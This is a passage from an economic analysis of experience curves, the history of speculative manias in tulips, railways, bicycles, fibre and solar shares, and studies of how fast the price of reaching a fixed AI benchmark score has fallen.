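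Lafond and colleagues found that this pattern doesn't hold across a much larger dataset, which includes 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and Ford vehicles, and unit-cost changes for more than 500 military products. Their clearest counterexample to the B-17 is Ford's M-20 armoured car. Ford started making it in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output dramatically by the spring of 1944, but labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. If savings had come only from running the factory at high volume, they should have reversed when volume fell.

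Across all the data, growing experience and a general trend over time each account for about half of the average fall in cost. This is probably the best available evidence that producing more of something makes it cheaper. It also suggests that an ordinary experience curve, which attributes the whole fall to production, overstates the effect of production by about a factor of two, at least for products like these.

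In this result, "experience" covers anything that grows with cumulative production, including research that a company pays for because it expects to sell more. The average also hides large differences between products, some of which barely responded to experience. The general trend may include wartime effects, such as a whole economy getting used to making weapons, so the even split might not apply to a civilian industry in peacetime.

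### Costs that didn't fall

All the forecasting tests rely on products that somebody thought worth recording, and most of those were success stories. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol, sugar, maize and nuclear electricity, because their costs had shown no statistically significant decline.

Dropping these was reasonable, since Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how well one can forecast improving technologies. But they could identify those technologies only from the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Including the other 13 might not have raised the average error much, because a flat price is fairly easy to forecast. Flat prices are common. The price of coal has fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years with no clear trend, and Farmer reports that more than a hundred minerals have each changed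 in price by less than a factor of ten over a century.

A more serious bias comes from the products that never entered the database. Its compilers took many of their series from published studies of experience curves, and Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of data. A product that got cheaper quickly for four years and then disappeared would not have met that requirement. The database therefore doesn't show how many such products there were, which matters to anyone judging a young technology by its first few years.

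Nuclear power is the best-known case of a technology whose costs rose. The first commercial plant opened in 1956, around the time solar cells were first put to practical use. By 2013, the cost of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of more than 2,000. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States varied a lot but generally rose two- or threefold. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

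A workshop summary from the US National Academies lists American and French reactors and the Lockheed TriStar airliner as examples of "negative learning". The French case is more surprising than the American one because a single state-owned utility ordered long series of standardised designs, so costs should have fallen if experience reliably lowers them. Instead, the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that the real cost of building French reactors had risen over the course of the programme.

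South Korea may be an exception. In 2016 Jessica Lovering and colleagues published construction costs for reactors in seven countries and found that South Korea's had declined over several decades. Grubler and other critics objected that the comparison used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction, and that the Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit. Leaving out interest probably matters less for South Korea than elsewhere, because it built its reactors quickly, but the objection about the audit is harder to answer. If the figures are right, rising costs aren't inherent in nuclear technology and depend heavily on who builds the reactors and under what rules.

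Some of the increase elsewhere paid for safety. A reactor built in 1985 had to meet stricter requirements than one built in 1965, so the cost of a reactor of constant quality rose by less than the raw figures. It is hard to know how much less, because safety has no standard unit like the lumen-hour for light. Nuclear plants still supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, which shows that a technology can work and be worth having even if it doesn't get cheaper.

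### What a few steep years can support

If a product's cost has halved every year for four years, extending the trend gives a further 16-fold fall over the next four.

The formula from Farmer and Lafond shows how far to trust that number. They found that products which improve faster also have larger yearly shocks. Their fitted line is

K = 0.02 + 0.76r

where r is the yearly rate of decline in the natural logarithm of cost. For a cost that halves every year, r is 0.69 and K is about 0.55. With four years of data and a forecast four years ahead, T and n are both 4, and the typical error is 0.55 × √8, or about 1.55. That is a factor of 4.7 in either direction.

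The cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling by between 3.4-fold and 75-fold, and about a 4% chance of not falling at all. Because good and bad years come in runs, the real range is even wider. Four years of steep decline are decent evidence that the cost will keep falling, but poor evidence of how fast.

Even this calculation assumes that the product resembles those in the database. The fastest-improving technology in the database is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. Appenzeller and Altman estimate that AI prices fall tenfold each year, a 90% drop that is well outside the range on which anyone has tested these methods.

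The forecast also depends on whether the boom lasts. If costs depended only on time, they would keep falling at the same rate even if sales grew more slowly, but under Wright's law the yearly decline would slow in proportion to the growth of cumulative production. If time and production each accounted for half of the decline, as in the wartime data, halving that growth would reduce the yearly rate of decline by about a quarter, so a crash in investment would slow progress but not end it.

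Finally, the databases mix costs with prices. This matters little over several decades, because markups can shrink only so far, but it can matter a lot over four years. If sellers cut their markups by a factor of four in that time, a 16-fold fall in price would reflect only a fourfold fall in unit cost.

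## What happened to unit costs in speculative manias?

Railways, bicycles, fibre-optic networks and solar panels became much cheaper to make or use, even though many people who invested in them lost most of their money. The argument from falling prices assumes that manias raise asset prices without making anything cheaper to produce, which is true only of some manias, such as those in tulips, American houses and Bitcoin.

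### Tulips, houses and Bitcoin

In the autumn and winter of 1636–37, Dutch merchants bid up the price of tulip bulbs. *Tulipmania* reports that large bulbs rose fivefold in the last three months of 1636, and very small offsets (young bulbs that grow on a parent bulb) rose four- to tenfold. The market collapsed in February 1637, though nobody had found a cheaper way to grow tulips.

The most famous prices were for a few rare varieties. Ordinary bulbs sold by the pound, even at the height of the boom (Econbrowser, *For the love of tulips*, 2005). The economist Peter Garber argued in *Tulipmania* (1989) that most of the high prices were sensible, because rare bulbs normally start out expensive and then lose value quickly as growers propagate them. Suppose collectors will pay 1,000 guilders in total for all the bulbs of a new variety, and the number of bulbs doubles every year. The price per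 bulb then halves every year, but an owner who keeps all the offsets loses nothing. A low price five years later therefore doesn't prove that the first buyer overpaid. Garber made an exception for common bulbs, whose prices shot up and crashed within the last month and may have been a real bubble.

This explains a long decline well, but it can't rule out a crash. A bulb that lost 80% of its value in a week and then fell slowly could end up at the same price as one that fell steadily. A reviewer of Garber's later book in Times Higher Education (*Pulling the petals off the tulip myth*) still thought the peak prices looked too high. Either way, the price of a rare tulip could halve every year without any progress in horticulture, so a rapid fall in price isn't always a sign of better technology.

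American house prices rose by about 85% between early 2000 and mid-2006, according to the national Case-Shiller index, and then fell by about 27% by early 2012. The fall was small for a mania, but it did enormous damage because buyers had borrowed most of the money. Houses weren't getting cheaper to build. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the US Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) cites government data in which value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970, while productivity in the whole economy doubled. The paper uses physical measures of housing construction to test whether faulty measurement explains the decline, as many economists had thought, and finds that productivity stagnated at best over several decades. Builders also became less efficient at turning materials into buildings. Unit cost also depends on wages and material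 prices, but with productivity flat or falling there was little to bring it down. Part of what buyers paid for was land, which has no production cost.

Bitcoin is a stranger case because its unit cost tends to follow its price. New coins go to "miners", whose computers make vast numbers of guesses at the answer to a puzzle. About every ten minutes one of them succeeds, adds a block of transactions to the shared record and collects the new coins. If more computers join, the answers come faster, so roughly every two weeks the software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle to bring the average back to ten minutes. The cost of mining one coin is therefore about

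600cH/R

where c is the cost of one guess, H is the number of guesses all miners make per second, R is the number of new coins per block, and 600 is the number of seconds in ten minutes.

Chipmakers have enormously reduced the cost of each guess in bitcoin mining. But when guesses get cheaper or the coin's price rises, mining becomes more profitable, and miners add machines until a coin costs nearly as much to mine as it sells for. The number of coins awarded per block also halves about every four years. Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 that December, then fell to a little over $3,000 a year later. The rise in price made coins more expensive to produce, which is the opposite of an experience curve.

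### Railways and bicycles

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, but by 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. According to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*, investment across the economy rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847, then halved when the bubble burst, and unemployment doubled.

Fares are the best simple guide to how railways changed the cost of travel. An Act of 1844 required companies to run at least one train each weekday with third-class seats at no more than a penny a mile. An outside seat on a stagecoach had commonly cost more than twice as much, for a much slower journey. Fares are prices, not costs, but railways charged fares this low for decades, so they can't have been losing money on every trip. Most of the saving came from replacing horses with steam, which is a one-off change and not an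 experience curve.

Railway traffic grew about tenfold between 1850 and 1900, but investors in the 1840s expected too much of it too soon. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who has also studied the telecoms boom of the 1990s, argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand for all the planned lines. Some economic historians disagree and think dividends, growth and risk can explain the share prices without a bubble.

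The evidence on costs is much better for the British bicycle boom of the 1890s. Bicycles had recently gained air-filled tyres, the diamond-shaped frame and seamless steel tubes, and by 1896 British factories were making about 750,000 a year. That April, promoters bought the Pneumatic Tyre Company for £3 million, ten times its nominal capital, and soon floated it again as Dunlop for £5 million. Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, built an index of bicycle, tube and tyre shares from old newspapers. The index rose by 261% between January and May 1896, then lost 76% of its peak value by the end of 1898. A newer index from Quinn and Turner (2025), in *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble*, shows a rise of 184% and a fall of 73%.

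To test whether the shares were overpriced, Quinn asked how fast dividends would have had to grow to justify them. If a share costs p, its current dividend is d, and investors expect a return of i, the implied growth rate is

g = (pi - d)/(p + d)

At a discount rate of 6.39%, the average return on British shares at the time, bicycle share prices in May 1896 implied dividend growth 89 percentage points higher than shareholders got over the next two years. The average dividend fell from 18% of a share's face value in May 1896 to 1.4% in 1899. By 1910, 113 of the 134 companies that Quinn could trace no longer existed in their original form.

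Meanwhile, factories were getting better at making bicycles. British companies bought automatic machine tools, many of them American, and one worker could now tend two or three machines instead of one. The Birmingham Small Arms Company alone spent £56,000 on bicycle-making machinery in the 1896–97 trading year, according to Harrison's *Growth, Entrepreneurship and Capital Formation in the United Kingdom's Cycle and Related Industries* (1977).

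Bicycle prices then fell steeply. The manufacturer Rudge-Whitworth listed its "Standard" bicycle at £20 until July 1897, when it cut the price to 12 guineas (£12.60), and then to 10 guineas (£10.50) in November 1898. By 1908 it was selling a bicycle for £5.75. The average price of an exported British bicycle fell from £6.45 in 1905 to £4.10 in 1914.

Part of the first price cut came from a lower markup. In a circular printed in the Evening Star's *Reduction in Prices of Bicycles*, Rudge-Whitworth attributed the cut to a huge increase in capacity and direct sales through its own depots, but also hoped that extra sales would make up for "the sacrifice we are making on the price of each machine". In 1900, a Coventry manager complained that makers were competing to sell the most machines at a loss.

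But Rudge-Whitworth didn't have much markup to cut, since its profits had been comparatively poor before it lowered prices. It then paid a 10% dividend every year from 1898 to 1900. It probably couldn't have done that after nearly halving its price unless its unit cost had also fallen a lot. The old £20 was a list price, which dealers often discounted, so the true price cut was smaller than it looks. But bicycles also gained freewheels and better brakes in these years, so buyers were getting more for their money.

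During the boom, British makers concentrated on expensive bicycles for fashionable customers. Rudge-Whitworth made its first big price cut several months after bicycle shares began their long slide in March 1897. An investor who waited for falling prices as proof that the technology was sound would have seen them just as the shares were collapsing. Price competition contributed to that collapse by destroying the companies' profits.

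### Fibre and solar panels

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid enormous amounts of long-distance fibre while engineers rapidly cut the cost of sending data through it. The NASDAQ share index, which included many technology companies, more than doubled in the year to March 2000. By October 2002 it had lost 77% of its value, according to Quinn and Turner.

Investors had been relying on a false statistic. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days and credited it to UUNET, a large network operator (Odlyzko 2010, mailing-list post *off-topic*). According to Odlyzko's follow-up post (2010), UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not about traffic. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year, but traffic was actually doubling about once a year. Over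 four years, the claim implies 25,000-fold growth, compared with 16-fold at the true rate.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* considers the similar claim that internet traffic doubled every three months. If it had done so from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown 17 million-fold. Each of 500 million users would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, but most had modems that carried at most 28,000 and were online for less than an hour a day. Traffic did grow that fast briefly in 1995 and 1996.

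The second mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole long-distance network. In Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*, the internet accounts for only 10% of the network's bandwidth at the end of 1997. Private data lines and similar services made up 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls made up another 45% and were growing by 10%. Four more years at those rates gives

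0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

so total demand grew about fourfold. Over the same four years, companies increased the length of fibre in the ground fivefold and engineers increased the amount of data each fibre could carry a hundredfold, which together multiplied potential capacity by 500.

Technical progress made this crash worse. If new equipment lets an existing fibre carry a hundred times as much data, nobody needs to lay more fibre for a long time, and the fibre already in the ground loses much of its value. The bankrupt operator 360networks had spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million. Equipment suppliers suffered most, while total revenue from telecoms services was still growing after the crash.

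Solar shares had a similar boom and bust a few years later. The American manufacturer First Solar went public at $20 a share in November 2006. Its shares passed $300 in the spring of 2008 and fell below $12 in June 2012. First Solar also published its manufacturing cost, so the cost does not have to be estimated from prices. It fell from $1.40 per watt in 2006 to $0.98 at the end of 2008 and about $0.73 at the end of 2011. The company roughly halved its unit cost, but anyone who bought at the peak and held until June 2012 lost more than 95%. The financial crisis explains some of the early fall in the share price, and competition explains much of the rest. Chinese manufacturers were building factories quickly, and module prices fell from about $4 per watt in 2008 to under $1 in 2012.

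### Cheaper and still unwanted

3D television soon got cheaper but, unlike railways, bicycles, bandwidth and solar panels, never found much demand. Manufacturers promoted it heavily from 2010, after the success of the film *Avatar*. A pair of Samsung's battery-powered 3D glasses cost around $150 that year and around $20 two years later. Millions of people owned a 3D set because the feature came with good televisions, but few of them watched much in 3D. The American sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013, and by 2017 the last big manufacturers had dropped the feature.

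The glasses probably got cheaper through real savings in manufacturing as well as discounts, but a low price couldn't make people want to wear them in their living rooms. Falling unit cost suggests that makers are solving a production problem, not that customers care about the product.

### Sorting the cases

| | Asset prices collapsed | No lasting collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit cost fell** | British railways (1840s), British bicycles (1890s), US telecoms (around 2000), solar shares (from 2008) | British railways (1830s), 3D television |
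| **Unit cost did not fall** | Dutch tulips (1637), US houses (from 2006), Bitcoin (2018) | Oil after 1970 |

The right-hand column needs some explanation. After the speculative excitement of Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, faded, investors kept paying for construction for about six more years, despite tight money and a sceptical public. According to *This time is different*, the lines turned out satisfactorily for them. 3D television never had a mania in its shares. Oil is included because the investor Jeremy Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, lists it among the few assets whose price rose far above its old trend for good reason. Oil's cost showed no significant decline in Farmer and Lafond's data.

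Bitcoin could fit either category. It passed its 2017 peak in late 2020, so people who bought at the top and held for three years got their money back. It then lost about three-quarters of its value again in 2021 and 2022.

Four of the seven collapses in the table involved falling unit costs, but the cases are hand-picked, so that fraction can't be generalized to all collapses. Most of the cases are famous because they ended in a crash, and the others are there to fill the table's remaining boxes. Adding a few property bubbles would lower the fraction, and adding the car and radio booms of the early twentieth century would raise it. Hand-picked cases can still refute a general rule, and the bicycle mania alone is enough to prove that a product can get cheaper while its makers' shares collapse.

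Estimating how often booms prove justified requires a sample chosen by a rule. Grantham's firm, GMO, defines a bubble as a price more than two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. It found over 300 bubbles and judged only a few to be genuine "paradigm shifts". This is a much better sample than seven famous disasters, but it covers every kind of asset, and the success rate for booms in rapidly improving technologies could be quite different.

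### What falling unit cost is evidence of

An observation favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two probabilities is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose that unit cost falls steeply in 90% of booms where the underlying technology is improving and in 5% of booms where it isn't. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's calculations of odds.) A steep fall in unit cost then has a likelihood ratio of 18, so someone who started at even odds should be about 95% confident that the technology is improving after seeing one. The exact figures hardly matter, because it is very difficult to keep cutting the cost of making something without getting better at making it.

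Suppose that unit cost falls steeply in 90% of technology booms with fair share prices and 80% of those with inflated ones. A steep fall then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125 for the hypothesis that the shares are fairly priced, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%. The 80% figure is high because manias in new technologies tend to involve technologies that really are improving, as the top left of the table suggests.

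A steep fall in unit cost would be somewhat better evidence about valuations for someone who knew nothing else about the boom. If half of all overpriced booms are in things like houses and tulips, the share of overpriced booms with steep cost declines drops from 80% to perhaps 45%. The likelihood ratio then rises to 2, and a 50% chance that the boom is not overpriced becomes 67%. But investors usually know what kind of asset they are buying, which already gives them most of this information.

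A little accounting explains why the link to valuations is so weak. If a company sells Q units at unit cost C and markup m, its profit before fixed costs is

QC(m - 1)

When unit cost falls tenfold and the percentage markup stays the same, a company has to sell ten times as many units to earn the same profit. If competition also reduces the markup, it has to sell even more. In American long-distance telecoms, demand grew only fourfold in the four years when the capacity of a fibre grew a hundredfold. A falling unit cost benefits shareholders only if customers buy much more of the product or the company keeps some of the saving, and a falling cost curve guarantees neither.

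Several manias coincided with large falls in unit cost, and probably sped some of them up by paying for factories, so the first premise of the argument from falling prices is false as stated. The conclusion that a boom has real progress behind it can still be true, because there was real progress behind bicycles and fibre too. But those cases also show that a boom with real progress behind it can be a mania.

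### Why sound technologies attract manias

The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi published one explanation in 2009, a model in which rational investors produce what looks just like a bubble. At first, only a few small companies use the new technology. Its failure would barely affect the rest of the economy, so investors who own a wide range of shares don't demand much extra return for the risk. As the technology spreads, everyone's income comes to depend on it, and investors can no longer avoid the risk by diversifying. They therefore demand a higher return, which means paying less for the same expected profits.

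A rise in the return investors require can greatly reduce a share's price. Suppose a share will pay a £5 dividend next year and dividends will grow by 3% a year. An investor who wants a 5% return will pay 5/(0.05 - 0.03), or £250. One who wants 8% will pay only £100. If the required return rises from 5% to 8%, the share loses 60% of its value, even though nobody has become less optimistic about the company.

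In an earlier paper, Pástor and Veronesi also showed that uncertainty about growth can raise share prices. Suppose a share will pay a £5 dividend next year and investors require a 5% return. If they expect dividends to grow by 2% a year, the share is worth £167. If growth is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, the share is worth either £100 or £500, for an average of £300. The prospects of new technologies are very uncertain, so shares in the companies developing them can be reasonable bets even when they look extremely expensive.

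Quinn tested the 2009 model on bicycle shares with mixed results. As the model predicts, the shares were far more volatile than those of large established companies, and their volatility peaked around June 1896, when bicycles were in widespread use. But the model also predicts that prices should hit bottom around then, and they kept falling until 1900. Bicycle shares also did not start to move more closely with the rest of the market, which is the change in risk on which the model depends. This is strong evidence against the model as an account of the bicycle mania, but weaker evidence about railways or the internet, because bicycles were never important enough for their failure to threaten the whole economy.

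Quinn prefers the explanation of Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological revolutions. In her account, a new technology brings high early profits, investors have cheap money to place, and people start buying shares to resell them. Financial History (2021) adds that nobody has much information for valuing a truly new technology, and that press excitement draws in more buyers and encourages the belief that old valuation methods no longer apply. A plentiful supply of shares also helps a mania grow. Quinn and Turner (2020), in *Wheeler-Dealers*, count nearly 700 flotations of bicycle companies between 1895 and 1897.

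Betting against a mania may also be dangerous. Short sellers sell shares they don't own and hope to buy them later for less. If a promoter has quietly bought up most of the shares, the short sellers have to pay whatever the promoter asks. *Squeezing the Bears* (Quinn, 2016) examines this risk as a reason bicycle shares could stay overpriced for so long.

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch's 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes* compares 88 technologies from about 150 years, including ones that had no bubble, which a list of famous crashes would leave out. It finds that bubbles depend on four things: how uncertain the technology's future is, whether it makes a good story, whether the public can buy shares in companies that specialise in it, and whether inexperienced investors are paying attention. Falling unit cost isn't one of the four, though it surely helps with the story. These factors may also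 explain why 3D television had no mania of its own. It had a good story, but investors could mostly buy into it only through companies like Samsung and Sony, where it was a small part of the business.

The people who lost money on bicycle shares weren't especially ignorant. Quinn and Turner compared the shareholder lists of 25 companies before and after their shares peaked. Wealthy gentlemen who lived near a stock exchange held more of the shares after the peak, when prices were falling. Company directors and people in the bicycle trade, who presumably knew most about what a bicycle cost to make, had been selling.

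## How fast has the price of a fixed level of AI performance fallen?

The price of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark fell roughly 5- to 13-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, according to two of the most detailed studies. Other estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things, covered different years and chose different scores.

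Nearly all the figures come from public price lists, so they mix changes in unit cost with changes in markup.

### From price lists to a yearly rate

The usual method is to take a well-known model's score as the threshold, plot the logarithm of the lowest price at each date for a model that reaches it, and fit a straight line.

If P is the price and t is the time in years, the line is

ln P = a - rt

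and the price falls by a factor of e^r each year.

Ben Cottier, Tom Adamczewski and two colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI applied this method to six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). One of the six was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023. The data from Epoch AI list the models that successively lowered the price of that score:

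| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

Sellers charge different rates for input tokens (the text a customer sends) and output tokens (the text the model writes), so these prices are averages that give the input rate three times the weight of the output rate.

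A line through the logarithms of the six prices has an r of about 3.7, which means the price fell about 40-fold a year. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a slower rate of about 27-fold a year, because the price fell 312-fold in 21 months, from $37.50 to $0.12. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above the first actual price, at $53, and ends below the last one, at $0.08.

Prices measured this way fall in jumps. The price fell 12-fold when Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, within a week of Mistral Large's release, but it hardly moved over the last seven months of the series. Haiku also only just reached the 33% bar. If the bar had been 34%, the lowest price would have stayed at $6 for at least six more weeks. On a test of 198 questions, luck alone typically moves a score by about three points, and random guessing gets 25%. A model just above the bar may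 therefore be no better than one just below it.

Across six benchmarks, Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The steepest trend, for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on only four prices. That price fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, or about 62-fold in seven months, and extending that pace to a full year gives the 900-fold figure. Much of the drop came from one model, Microsoft's small open-weight Phi 4. Without it, the next cheap models to reach that score would have been DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a line through their prices gives a fall of roughly 150-fold a year. Cottier and colleagues warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

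The longest trend in the data, from November 2021 to October 2024, is more dependable. It shows prices falling about 12-fold a year. This is close to Appenzeller's tenfold, as expected, because both track the price of matching GPT-3's score on MMLU.

### Tokens, questions and correct answers

Since late 2024, many of the best models have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. Customers also pay for the tokens used for this work, so the price per token is no longer a good guide to the total bill. The table compares two imaginary models and leaves out the small charge for input tokens.

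| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Output tokens per question | 500 | 10,000 |
| Price per question | 0.5 cents | 2 cents |
| Share of answers correct | 50% | 80% |
| Price per correct answer | 1 cent | 2.5 cents |

Model B costs one-fifth as much as Model A per token but four times as much per question. If customers switch from A to B, an analyst who tracks the price per token will record a large price cut, even though customers pay more per question. The price per token can also understate the fall in the price per question, if a new model needs fewer tokens than an old one to reach the same score.

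Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, measure the price of a correct answer, as in the bottom row. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, a customer needs 1/R attempts on average, so a correct answer costs

C/R

This assumes that the attempts are independent. The customer also has to be able to recognise a correct answer to know when to stop paying for more attempts.

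If a model never solves a problem, C/R is infinite, so Erol and colleagues assume that the customer hires a human expert whenever that is cheaper. With an expert available, a correct answer on GPQA Diamond costs $14.07 on average using GPT-4o and $8.18 using o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released eight months later. A model's own attempt usually costs cents, so most of the $8.18 is probably the expert's fee. Cost-of-pass is therefore a good guide to what a customer would spend to get all the answers right, but it tracks the price of AI alone poorly, because the expert's fee doesn't fall as models get cheaper.

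The study's data run only from May 2024 to February 2025. Gundlach and colleagues quote its yearly falls as 24.5-fold on MATH 500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024, a harder competition exam. The expert's fee may explain some of that gap, since models still failed some AIME problems.

### The price of running a whole benchmark

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of complete benchmark runs. They took past prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a website that tracks AI models and their prices, and multiplied these prices by Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

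Instead of choosing one score, they used models at every score and fitted the equation

ln P = β₀ + β₁ ln(S/(1 - S)) + β₂t

where P is the price of running the benchmark, S is the score as a fraction and t is the time in years. The β₁ term allows for the fact that better scores usually cost more. The expression ln(S/(1 - S)), called the logit, stretches the scale near 100%, where gains are harder to make, so that going from 90% to 95% counts as the same step as going from 50% to 68%. The yearly change in price at a constant score is then β₂. If β₂ is -1.67, the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

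The main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, because a customer who wanted that score would have no reason to buy it. A model whose price changes is counted more than once, so the table gives the number of prices, not models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Prices used | Yearly fall | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall with no models dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
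| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The headline range of a five- to tenfold yearly fall in price is a fair summary of the central estimates, but there is too little data to conclude much about software engineering. The interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from a 32-fold yearly fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

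The equation also wrongly assumes that prices fall equally fast at every score. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score, fitted each band separately, and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In a middle band, from 40% to 60%, the price fell in a single sudden drop that no straight line fits well. Over the same period, the best model available at each date became more expensive to run.

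### Thirteenfold a year since 2023

Epoch AI's later, larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter. After a year, that leaves 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original price, a 13-fold fall. A shorter summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives annual falls of 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

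Customers can now choose how long many models reason. Roodman and Emberson looked for the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached each score. This is closer to how a careful buyer would choose, because a strong new model that answers briefly can often match an older one that reasoned at length.

The summary's main example is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond. Roodman and Bye write that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025 and it could reach this score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price.

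OpenAI released o3-mini on that date and the full o3 in April, but the price fits the full o3 better. Thirty cents buys about 68,000 output tokens at o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million, which is a lot for one multiple-choice question, and 7,500 at o3's launch price of $40. The date and the price may therefore belong to different models. If the starting point is o3 in April, the fall took about 15 months and was even faster than stated in the summary.

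The other end of the comparison depends on a recent price cut. Luna launched at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to the software developer Simon Willison. OpenAI lowered the price by 80% on 30 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). The output price fell to $1.20, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that such cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks.

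The example probably uses the reduced price, because at the launch price $0.0004 would have bought at most 67 output tokens, which leaves hardly any room for reasoning. At the launch price, the fall would have been 145-fold instead of 725-fold.

Even at the reduced price, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 output tokens, while the older model used at least 7,500. Shorter answers therefore account for a factor of at least 20 in the 725-fold price drop, which tracking token prices alone would miss.

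The summary also says that prices have fallen 13-fold a year for the past five years, but the benchmark measurements cover only the last three. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the full report as saying "over the past three years". For November 2021 to 2023, Roodman and Bye cite only "coarser evidence".

Cottier and colleagues' data offer a rough check on those early years. Matching GPT-3's score on MMLU cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021, $20 in September 2022 and $2 in March 2023. From first to last, the price fell about 14-fold a year, which supports the claim. But this is one score on one test, and all three prices came from one seller, OpenAI.

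### The fall slows as a score gets older

Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year). They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium. Part of the early drop may also come from the method, because the first model to reach a score is often a flagship that scores well above it, so its price includes the extra ability.

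If the rate declines evenly between those two values, the price of reaching a given score falls about 140-fold in the first 18 months and about 350-fold in the first two years, compared with 169-fold over two years at a steady 13-fold a year. The 725-fold drop in the example is therefore about five times as large as a typical one. At Luna's launch price, it would have been almost exactly typical.

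This slowing probably explains much of the gap between Gundlach and colleagues' score bands. Models reached the high GPQA Diamond scores late in their data, so prices for those scores were new and falling quickly. The lowest scores were already old and cheap in April 2024. Because the high scores are mostly also the recent ones, it is hard to tell whether difficulty has a separate effect.

It also means that 13-fold is an average over scores of different ages, not a constant rate for any particular score. The average stays high partly because AI companies keep reaching new scores. If they stopped, the scores in the sample would age and the average would drift towards 4.7-fold or lower, even if each score kept getting cheaper exactly as earlier ones had. Somebody who relies on a model of 2024 quality and expects its price to fall tenfold every year will probably be disappointed.

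### Prices across the whole market in 2025 and 2026

These studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score, whereas Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures how far list prices fell across the whole market after adjusting for quality. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and gave as many of them as possible a single capability score, estimated from their results on 64 benchmarks. A regression then compares the prices of equally capable models in different months. The result is called a hedonic index, which economists have long used for computers.

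The price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or only 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 59%. The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% under other methods of handling errors in the capability scores and choosing the benchmarks that anchor them.

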